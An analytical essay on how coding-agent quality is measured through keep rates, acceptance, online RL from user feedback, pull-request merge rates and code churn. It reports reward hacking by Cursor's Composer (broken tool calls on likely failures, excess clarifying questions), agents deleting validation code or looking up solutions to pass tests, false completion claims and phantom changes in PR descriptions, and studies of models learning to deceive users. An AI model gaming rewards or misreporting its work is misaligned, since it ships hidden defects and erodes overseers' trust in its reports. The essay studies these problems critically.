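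In another test, Cursor found that using a more expensive model to summarise long conversations made a negligible difference to the quality measures, so it decided that the model wasn't worth the cost. That was probably right, but neither measure would have shown it if better summaries had prevented defects that users overlook.

Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says Cursor tracks several signals and looks for consistent movement across them. This protects it against a quirk in any one signal, but not against something that pushes them all in the same direction.

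### When the user moves on

Moving on is evidence of success only if users do it more often after a success than after a failure. Suppose an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks, and users move on after 80% of the successes (they want some change after the rest) and 20% of the failures. They then move on 64 + 4 = 68 times, and only 4 of those 68, or 5.9%, follow a failure.

If the agent instead falsely reports success whenever it fails, and the users believe it, they move on after 80% of the failures too. They then move on in 64 + 16 = 80 cases, of which 16 are failures. That is 20%, the same as the agent's overall failure rate, so whether a user moves on no longer indicates whether the agent succeeded. The satisfaction measure rises from 68% to 80%.

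Keep Rate would also rise, as in the retention model, so two measures that can usually be checked against each other would both rise for the same bad reason.

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba interprets users' replies more cautiously. In *The Verification Horizon*, Wang, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, it labelled 76.6% of the engineers' messages neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The researchers also count accepting the result and adding a new requirement as implicit approval, but they told the labelling model to choose "neutral" when in doubt. Of the negative labels, 81.8% were high-confidence, compared with only 18.7% of the neutral ones, since a complaint is usually clear but the absence of one can mean many things.

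When the Qwen team trained a model on these conversations, neutral rounds counted neither for nor against the assistant's behaviour, although the model still learned to imitate them as ordinary text. A false report that the user believed would therefore often earn no extra reward, whereas it would count as a success under Cursor's reading.

### How Cursor Tab learns from acceptances

A company can use the same signal to compare two versions of a product and to train the next one. In reinforcement learning, the company gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Cursor first used its users' behaviour this way to train Tab, its completion model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

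Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive exactly when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show suggestions above that threshold and withhold the rest. Any other threshold t can be set by giving a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

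The method needs fresh data after every update, because the calculation assumes that the model being trained also produced the suggestions. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect their reactions.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. As with GitHub's May 2025 release, the benefit was fewer interruptions, which was Cursor's aim. The simplified reward does not measure correctness, so a suggestion with a faulty condition scores the same as a correct one if users are equally likely to accept it.

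GitHub now trains on a different signal, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). The reward comes from a language model that grades each suggestion as good or bad. The A/B tests that follow include accepted and retained characters among their measures. In the test of the final model, users dismissed about 10% fewer suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accepted and retained characters declined, also not significantly.

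A language model's grades can also be wrong, but GitHub mostly keeps usage figures out of the training, so they can still serve as a check. Training on them would make them less reliable because of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. There are usually several ways to raise a number, and optimisation favours the easiest, even if it isn't the one people intended. Wang and colleagues argue that training therefore widens the gap between a reward and what users want. Choosing between two finished models by an A/B test also optimises for the metric, but much less than training does through thousands of small adjustments aimed directly at it.

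### Composer's five-hour training loop

Cursor later extended the approach from completions to Composer, its own model for coding agents. Companies usually train such models on simulated programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they use real people instead. One cycle takes about five hours:

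1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates from the rewards how to adjust the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of internal tests, including one called CursorBench, to make sure that it has not become significantly worse.
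5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users and the next cycle starts.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say whether the first two changes are relative.

If the 2.28% rise is relative, an agent like Agent A in the retention model could achieve it by cutting its defective changes from 20% to about 16%. It would get about the same rise if its users noticed 40% of defects instead of 50%. Either change could also explain the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups.

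The internal tests in step 4 make the second explanation less likely, because CursorBench measures whether solutions are correct. But a new version only has to do no worse on these tests, so one whose code is kept more often without being more correct would pass. Jain also explains that Cursor creates the tasks by tracing code that developers committed back to the original request to an agent. The committed code serves as the reference solution, so a fault that its developer overlooked could end up in the test.

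User feedback is also only the last stage of Composer's training. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the model first learns reasoning and tool use in simulation, because people would not use a bad model and without users there is no feedback. Simulation also lets a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, while a real user provides only one attempt. This earlier training limits how far a flaw in the user-based reward can distort the model. It is hard to judge from outside how large such a flaw might be, because Cassano declined to describe the reward for the simulated tasks and said only that, for the user-based reward, Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad".

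### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions on which Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward.

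Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a discarded example is in effect worth 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, which Cursor wanted to do nothing when its chances were poor. But an agent that does nothing fails at its job. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem, which Cursor fixed by counting broken calls as negative examples.

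The second loophole was in the part of the reward that depended on edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function until the behaviour stabilised.

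Keep Rate alone could have made this second problem look like progress. If an agent makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 60%, its Keep Rate is (54 + 24) / 100 = 78%. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, its Keep Rate rises to 90%, but the number of edits that users keep falls from 78 to 54. A company that uses Keep Rate therefore also needs to track how many edits the agent makes.

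### Whether real users are harder to fool than a benchmark

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to exploit the reward, but argue that doing so without being caught is also harder. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing beyond the benchmark exposes it. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition better.

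Simulated rewards are easy to exploit, though developers can build checks to limit this. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025), longer training raised an agent's measured success with pull requests to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. Wang and colleagues found that 28.6% of one model's attempts passed the tests by cheating, for example by looking up the original solution. After they filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agent's behaviour during training, the share that cheated fell to 0.6%, and the share of legitimate solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

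Cursor's argument is convincing for faults that users see at once. If the program crashes or the new button does nothing, the user complains or reverts the change, and the model loses reward. The Qwen team's results support this. They trained one model only to imitate the engineers' conversations with the assistant, and a second also to favour what had pleased the engineers and avoid what had annoyed them. The second model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems graded by tests, while the first solved 54.2%. On an internal benchmark, the second solved 28.1% and the first 14.8%. Users' comments on an agent's work evidently contain a good deal of information about whether the code is correct.

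Live users can also catch things that a benchmark misses. Jain mentions cases in which the agent's output scored well with an automatic grader but did not work well for developers. (Even so, Cursor found the excess of clarifying questions by monitoring, although users could see every one of the questions.)

The argument fails for faults that users do not see. For example, the invoice export leaves out the last day of the month, but the user tries it once, finds a plausible list and moves on. The reward reflects only what the user noticed, not whether the export was complete. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and Cursor may have trained several new versions before the accountants could discover the missing invoices.

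Training can reward false claims of completion. Suppose the agent's own test of the export fails. If it reports the failure, the user will probably ask for a repair, which may count as a dissatisfied follow-up. If it claims that the test passed, the user may move on. The false claim receives a higher reward whenever it makes a complaint less likely than the honest report does, and training would then make such claims more common. Yang and colleagues' sample of work reports showed that agents already make them often enough for training to reinforce them.

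Experiments have shown that training on users' reactions can teach a model to deceive, though not yet for coding agents trained on keep rates. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would barely change an average over all users.

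The evidence from programming is weaker than it first appeared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, students approved more of a model's incorrect programs after the model's training. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the set-up may explain many of the paper's findings. When they corrected the bugs in one of its experiments, the effect did not reappear. They also note that the reward for the programming task came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from human judgement.

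The experiment is therefore a poor demonstration of what human feedback does, but it still resembles the situation of a user who tries only the ordinary case. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also reports an experiment in which a model earned its reward only if its program passed every test, and the rise in wrongly approved programs was much smaller. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Neither of the two loopholes Cursor describes involved a false report, and we can't tell from its A/B figures whether Composer has learned to make false reports.

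### What acceptance means when edits are approved automatically

Users now often let agents work without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from early 2026, in which new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to the software company Cosmic's account of the study.

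Cursor's data show a similar shift. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that automatic acceptance in these data rose from about 10% to around 40% in 2026. The article's heading describes the figures as a share of changes, but its text describes them as a share of developers, so they are better evidence of the direction of the shift than of its exact size.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%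 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several of its plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It does not check whether the code does what the user asked for, so it would let through an export with a wrong condition.

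Automatic approval can raise an acceptance rate without any change in the code. Suppose users accept 90% of the edits they look at, and the tool counts automatic approvals as acceptances. If 10% of edits are approved automatically, the overall rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 91%. If 40% are, it is 94%. Acceptance of an automatically approved edit shows only that the user chose a setting, perhaps weeks earlier. That choice may reflect how much the user trusts the agent in general, but not the quality of the particular edit.

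People still exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plan approval is therefore probably a more informative measure than approval of single steps, although an agent can carry out a good plan incorrectly.

Keep Rate is less affected by the change, because users can still delete or rewrite an edit they never approved. But they have to notice the problem later, and many won't read the code closely. Cursor reports that the median pull request more than doubled in size during 2026, and that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a chat while another agent was running. Later review doesn't always catch what users miss. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 agent pull requests in significant repositories in the summer of 2026.

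Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours at a time and users to respond less often. They think users' feedback will be clearer because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That should be true when it's obvious whether the outcome works. But after several hours of unattended work, the user also has much more code to check and more reason to rely on the agent's report of what it did.

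## Merge rates of agents' pull requests

Merging is a stricter form of acceptance than keeping an edit in a private copy, because a maintainer has to decide that the code belongs in the project's main version. Maintainers may never have seen the agent at work. They judge the pull request by the changed lines, the results of any automated tests and a description that the agent often wrote. Any defects they notice never reach the people who depend on the software. A merge rate could therefore be a better measure of correctness than an acceptance rate or Keep Rate, if somebody reviews the code.

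### The AIDev dataset

Most of the evidence on agents' merge rates comes from AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version with 932,791 pull requests that five agents made in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. The agents are OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use only the 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), which leaves out many inactive and experimental projects.

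The first paper on the AIDev dataset, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), identifies agents' pull requests by searching for branches whose names start with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", for Devin's own account, and for the words "Co-Authored-By: Claude". If an agent works on a developer's machine and leaves none of these traces, its pull request counts as human. This probably happens often with Cursor and Claude Code, which people mainly use locally, so comparisons with "human" pull requests may understate the differences between agents and humans.

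### Merge rates by agent

The merge rate also depends on whether open pull requests are included. Li and colleagues reported that projects with at least 500 stars had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests by 22 June 2025. But they counted open pull requests as not merged, and about 30% of Copilot's were still open. Maintainers had merged 54% of the ones they had decided on.

The table uses only closed pull requests. The first column gives rates recalculated from that paper. The second column, except for its human figure, comes from *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), which gives separate rates for pull requests with and without test files. The human figure comes from *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026). The third column is calculated from the counts in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software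 Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a study of Python projects.

| Author | To June 2025, 500+ stars | To August 2025, 100+ stars (without / with tests) | To November 2025, Python, 100+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 75% | 86% / 85% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 62% | 71% / 72% | 76% |
| Cursor | 71% | 76% / 72% | 54% |
| Copilot | 54% | 54% / 57% | 69% |
| Devin | 50% | 61% / 44% | 38% |
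| Humans | 83% | 83% | – |

Cursor is well ahead of Copilot in the first two columns and well behind it in the third, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking agents. They also describe the agents of 2025, which are now several model generations old. Overall averages are even less informative, because they depend heavily on Codex. In the Python projects, maintainers merged 77% of all agents' pull requests but only about 55% of those from agents other than Codex. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) also uses AIDev, but only projects with at least 500 stars, where 6,774 of 11,048 closed pull requests (61%) were merged.

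A newer version of AIDev runs to October 2025 and covers six agents. Codex still accounts for 49.6% of the dataset's 71,677 pull requests, and *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) warns that patterns in the pooled data can contradict those in each agent's data.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, made a more careful comparison for one agent. They matched 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025 with 567 human ones by the same people in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Because the same people submitted both sets, the gap can't come from maintainers trusting some contributors more than others, although people may have given the agent different work. Similar shares of the merged pull requests went in without revision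 (54.9% for the agent, 58.5% for humans). People most often revised the agent's pull requests to fix bugs, so review was catching some defects.

Rejections, however, are weak evidence of defects. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 had no explanation. Others were dropped in favor of a different solution, were too large to review, or existed only to trigger automated checks. Watanabe and colleagues could attribute only one rejection to code that introduced bugs or broke something.

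### Why raw merge rates mislead

Maintainers merge some kinds of work more readily than others. The first AIDev paper reports that they merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of humans', but merged agents' features and bug fixes less often than humans'. Mistakes in documentation do less harm because they rarely break a program.

Differences in the tasks they get explain little of Codex's lead over Copilot in merge rate, which is around 30 points. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's workload and 20% of Codex's, according to Haque and colleagues. Average merge rates are about 89% for documentation, 84% for tests, 79% for features and 72% for bug fixes, calculated from data in a study of pull request descriptions discussed below. If each agent's pull requests were merged at the average rate for their task, Codex's merge rate would be about 79% and Copilot's about 77%. Even these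 averages partly reflect which agent did the work, since *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) shows that Codex made 69% of the agents' feature pull requests but only 54% of their bug fixes.

A more likely reason is that tools differ in when a pull request is opened. Copilot opens one before it has changed any files, so its failed attempts count against it. With other tools, a user may be able to see the result first and open a pull request only if it looks good. Suppose two agents each succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers merge only the successes. If every attempt by the first agent becomes a pull request, its merge rate is 60%. If users of the second agent discard 30 of its 40 failures before opening a pull request, its merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%.

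Users with the necessary permissions can also merge their own agent's work. This seems common with Codex, judging by how quickly its pull requests close. Haque and colleagues found that half of its pull requests without tests closed within about two minutes. Half of those with tests closed in under a minute, although the median one changed 133 lines, too many to review in that time. The user may have read the code before opening the pull request, but a merge that fast involves no further review.

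Codex's merge rate is high even where people take longer, so instant merges don't fully explain its high overall rate. Among its pull requests that had tests and were linked to an issue (a public request for a fix or feature), maintainers took a median of almost 18 hours and merged 81.5%.

Human pull requests often lack reviews too. Li and colleagues found no explicit review for 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of human ones, though someone may read a change and merge it without leaving a review. Some reviewers were also bots. Copilot's own review bot wrote 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests, and a reviewer from the same company may well overlook the same things as the agent. Unreviewed merges also matter for later maintenance (see the section on bugs and security weaknesses).

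### Descriptions that do not match the code

The description of a pull request is often the closest thing to a work report that a maintainer sees. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev for descriptions that did not fit the changes. They gave each a similarity score between 0 and 1:

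s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The second part checks whether the pull request changes the kinds of files that the description mentions, so a claim to have added tests scores badly if no test file changed. The third compares the wording with the type of task. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team used these labels to set the mismatch threshold at 0.61.

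By this standard, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, were mismatched. In the hand-labelled sample, 74% of the pull requests that the score flagged were true mismatches, and the score flagged 55% of all true mismatches. If both rates held for the whole dataset, the true number would be 406 × 0.74 / 0.55 ≈ 550, or 2.4%. This correction is rough because the sample was not a simple random one.

Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly wrong. The most common kind, at 45.4%, was "phantom changes", their term for descriptions of changes that the code does not contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

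Maintainers merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which produced 234 of the 406 mismatches and had only eight of them merged, so the raw gap probably overstates how well reviewers catch false claims. Without Copilot, the rates are about 62% and 82%, and the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20. Mismatches were still associated with fewer merges after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size.

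Copilot opens a pull request before it writes any code, which probably explains much of the difference. If it then stops, the description can list changes that it never made. One of the researchers' tips for reviewers is to check that the pull request isn't empty, and reviewers can reject an empty one without being good at detecting falsehoods. Mismatched pull requests also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others, which would be surprising if reviewers had studied them and found the claims to be false. Maintainers still merged 115 of them, although the code can be right when the description is wrong.

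This check would miss the false completion claims that matter most. If the agent adds a test file along with its false claim about the invoice export, the file types match, the length is reasonable, and nothing in the changed lines shows that the full-month test was never run. A reviewer would need the session log or have to run the export to find that out. The 1.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misreport their work. Yang and colleagues' 37% comes closer to measuring that.

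Pham and Ghaleb compared the wording of pull request descriptions with that of the commits they summarise. Agents scored slightly lower than humans on similarity (0.86 against 0.88), but did better at describing single commits. These results also don't show whether the claims are true, since a description and a commit message can contain the same error.

### Microsoft's experience with dotnet/runtime

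A report on a single project can describe things that a dataset of thousands of projects can't, such as how maintainers review. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) covers the core of .NET, Microsoft's software development platform, from May 2025 to 22 March 2026. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells the agent, but the report is open about the agent's failures. Maintainers asked Copilot for 878 pull requests. They merged 535 and closed 253 without merging them, a merge rate of 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own developers and 79.7% for outside contributors.

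The reviews were thorough, with a median of 10 comments on the agent's merged pull requests, against 7 on human ones. Maintainers added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, whereas someone other than the author did so in only 10% of human ones. Only 255 of the agent's 788 decided pull requests (32%) were merged without a human commit. A merge in this project is therefore much better evidence of sound code than a merge after one minute, but it reflects the reviewers' work as well as the agent's.

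The maintainers check the agent's claims. Copilot would claim, for example, that a change doubled the speed of some code without having measured it. The project merges no performance work without benchmark results, whoever wrote it, and performance pull requests had a merge rate of just 54.5%. The project's instructions for AI reviewers, as copied in Smithery's *dotnet/runtime Code Review*, are to treat a pull request's description as "claims to verify, not facts to accept".

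Even here, the merge rate changed for reasons other than the agent's skill. It rose from 38.1% to 69% after the team let the agent download the packages it needed and explained how to build the project. Of the closed pull requests, 44% expired because nobody looked at them within 30 days, while only 16% took a wrong approach. Documentation changes, which are easy to merge elsewhere, had a merge rate of 68.1%, lower than removing old code (84.7%) and writing tests (75.6%).

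One of Microsoft's newer projects, a C# toolkit for connecting AI models to other software, merged 77.3% of the same agent's pull requests. Its reviewers left about a tenth as many comments per 100 lines. The agent may have written better code because the toolkit is small and follows a written specification, but the merge rate alone can't show whether the code was better or the review was lighter.

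Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%), compared with 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). With only three reverts, the agent's true revert rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%, and Microsoft itself considers the difference meaningless. The agent had also opened 518 of its 878 pull requests since the start of January, so most of its code had had less than three months for problems to appear.

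Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting a change, and the agent's tests can make faults harder to notice. Test code made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added, and Microsoft warns that some of these tests treat existing wrong behaviour as correct. When a developer later fixes the bug, such a test fails and makes the fix look wrong.

Other faults lead to a new pull request instead of a revert. In one case, the agent fixed an error in how .NET decodes Base64 text when there is little room for the output. Reviewers asked for more tests, got them and merged the fix. The developer who had reported the bug then realised that it had further variants, reopened the issue and wrote another fix. The agent's lines were correct and stayed unchanged, so they count as merged, retained and never reverted, although they solved only part of the problem.

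## Industry reports on churn and failed deployments

The revert rate in dotnet/runtime describes a single project. Companies that sell analytics to engineering managers can follow thousands of teams for years, but they usually can't tell which lines an AI wrote, so they compare different years, or heavy and light users of AI.

GitClear has published a series of such reports since 2024. It also sells this kind of measurement, so it stands to gain if companies worry about churn and duplication, although it has also published results that favour AI. On its product page *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics*, it offers to show managers how much duplicated code AI assistants and junior developers are adding.

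### GitClear's yearly figures

For the first report, Harding and Kloster examined 153 million changed lines from January 2020 to December 2023. The lines came from commercial customers, such as Verizon, and popular open-source projects, such as Facebook's React. GitClear counts a line as "moved" if a developer cuts it from one place and pastes it unchanged into another file or function. Developers usually do this when they reorganise code so that several features can share it. A "copy/pasted" line appears in several files or functions within the same commit. GitClear counts two-week churn separately, so a churned line can also belong to another category.

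The second report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covers 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024. The code came from private repositories and 25 of the largest open-source projects, according to the LeadDev article *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025). In 2024, copy/pasted lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. Moved lines fell below 10% of changes, 44% less than the year before (Bowley, *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, 2025). GitClear also found more short-term churn.

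LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), a set of GitClear's slides, gives newer yearly figures. The table combines them with the figures from the first report.

| Year | Source | Churn | Moved | Copy/pasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First report | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 2021 | First report | 3.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| 2022 | First report | 4.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% |
| 2023 | First report | 5.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% |
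| 2024 | First report (projection) | 7.1% | 13.4% | 11.6% |
| 2022 | Slides | 3.3% | 20.6% | 9.6% |
| 2025 | Slides | 5.1% | 6.9% | 16.9% |

Harding and Kloster warned that churn would double between 2021 and 2024. They had an OpenAI model project this by fitting a curve to the four earlier years. Churn was still only 5.1% in 2025, but moved code fell further than projected, and copy/pasted code rose further.

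GitClear's figures for past years also changed between publications. Churn in 2022 was 4.0% in the first report and 3.3% in the slides. That difference is more than a third of the rise from 3.3% to 5.1%, so comparing figures from two GitClear reports can be badly misleading.

### Why yearly averages say little about AI code

GitClear opens the second report by asking whether AI-assisted code differs measurably from other code. The early reports can't show whether it does, because they compare code from different years, and much else changed in the industry over that period. Harding acknowledged in 2026 that all the data GitClear had presented until then were long-term correlations.

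Harding and Kloster reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, which they assumed was 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. With three data points, almost anything that grew during those years would correlate strongly with churn. The calendar year correlates with churn at about 0.95.

The timing of the fall in moved code also suggests that AI was not the only cause. The largest drop in the first report, 4.3 points, came in 2022. Harding and Kloster assume that at most a tenth of developers used Copilot that year. Even if that tenth had stopped moving code, the share of moved code would have fallen by only about 2.5 points, unless they also wrote far more code than everyone else.

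A change in GitClear's mix of customers could have a similar effect. Suppose established companies have 3% churn and startups have 8%. If the startups' share of the data grows from 10% to 50%, average churn rises from 3.5% to 5.5% without any change in how anybody works. That increase is close to the one GitClear reported between 2021 and 2023.

How much worse would AI code have to be to explain the later rise by itself? Suppose AI wrote a quarter of the new lines in 2025, and human code still churned at the 2022 rate of 3.3%. The churn rate x of AI code then has to satisfy

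0.75 × 3.3% + 0.25 × x = 5.1%

which gives x = 10.5%, more than three times the human rate. Studies that follow individual lines in open-source projects don't find a gap of that size.

The fall in moved code is harder to dismiss. Moved lines are measured as a share of all changed lines, so more new code lowers the figure even if developers move as many lines as before. But the total number of changed lines would have had to triple to account for the whole fall from 20.6% to 6.9%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports that the median developer's productivity grew by 9% between 2022 and 2025. Productivity is not the same as changed lines, but developers probably do move less code than they used to.

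Code duplication can leave latent defects because any fault in the original is copied with it. If a developer fixes one copy without knowing about the other four, those four stay in the codebase and count as retained.

### Developers compared by their use of AI

In January 2026 GitClear published its first comparison based on direct records of AI use. Harding took data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code for 2,172 developer-weeks (one developer's work in one week) at commercial companies between September and December 2025. The report measures output mainly in Diff Delta, GitClear's own unit for durable, substantive changes to code.

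According to the summary, heavy AI users have 4 to 10 times the output of non-users and 9 times the churn. Based on these round figures, their churn per unit of durable code could be anywhere from slightly less than that of non-users (9/10 = 0.9 times) to more than double (9/4 = 2.25 times). The weekly figures for each group narrow this range.

| | Non-users | Regular users | Power users |
|---|---|---|---|
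| Durable code (Diff Delta) | 221 | 938 | 3,084 |
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 173 |
| Churned lines per 100 units of durable code | 4.1 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Same, relative to non-users | 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

Both groups of AI users therefore had more churn relative to their output than non-users did. (Harding's ratio for regular users is 2.24 because it uses an average of several output measures.) The lower ratio for power users is hard to interpret because there were few of them. If AI use by itself caused churn, one might expect the heaviest users to have the highest ratio.

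Harding cautions that the groups contain different kinds of people. Senior engineers and startups often adopt AI early, and the median startup developer pushes 89% more durable code than the median developer at a large company. People also use more AI in weeks when they have few meetings and are building something new, which would probably bring more code and more rewriting even without AI. When Harding compared regular users' output with their own a year earlier, it had risen by only about 25%.

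These cautions also apply to the ninefold difference in churn, because it comes from the comparison between groups. The figures show that people who used AI in a given week did a lot of rewriting, but not whether AI wrote the churned lines.

Some of the rewriting may be a good sign. Regular users wrote four times as much test code as non-users, while colleagues spent only about three times as long reviewing their work. Harding suggests that senior developers produce heavy churn by polishing the AI's code before it reaches a reviewer. In the earlier retention model, they would have a high d, meaning they notice a large share of the defects. But Harding doesn't establish whether the proportionally shorter reviews let more defects through, and leaves that question to later research.

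### Duplication and error masking in 623 million changes

GitClear conducted its next study with GitKraken, which makes software for Git users. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports the main findings from 623 million code changes between 2023 and 2026. Repeated blocks of five or more lines became 81% more common, and moved code fell by 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%. Churn rose "only somewhat", which Harding called encouraging.

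The rise in duplication is hard to reconcile with the second report, which, according to LeadDev, found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks during 2024 alone. Either much of that increase later reversed, or GitClear changed its sample or counting method. The study again compares earlier years with later ones, and about a quarter of the commits were AI-assisted.

GitClear's most relevant finding for latent defects is a 47% rise in what it calls obfuscation, the density of code that hides signs of a problem, for example by catching an error and continuing to run. According to Harding, writing code that never throws an error is easier for a model than determining which inputs a function might receive.

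This is a count of the quiet failures that *AIRA* described from engineers' impressions. Error masking can keep churn low while making the software worse when it hides a defect. Not every caught error hides one, because a program should often continue when, say, an optional picture fails to load.

### Failed deployments in DORA's surveys

Companies can also look at what happens when the software runs. A deployment, which puts a new version of a program into use, counts as failed if it causes a problem that engineers must fix urgently, such as an outage.

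Failed deployments reveal some defects that barely affect churn. Suppose a company pushes 10,000 new lines in a month and deploys 50 times, and five deployments fail. If each repair changes two lines, the repairs add only 0.1 percentage points to churn. If ten deployments fail, the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but churn rises by only another 0.1 points. A repair adds nothing to churn if the faulty lines are more than two weeks old, or if engineers put the previous version back on the servers without editing anything. Whether a program crashes in production also doesn't depend on whether anyone believed the agent's claim that it had tested the code.

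However, failures count only if someone notices them. The faulty invoice export would deploy without trouble, and it would count as a failure only after the accountants found the missing invoices and the company released a fix.

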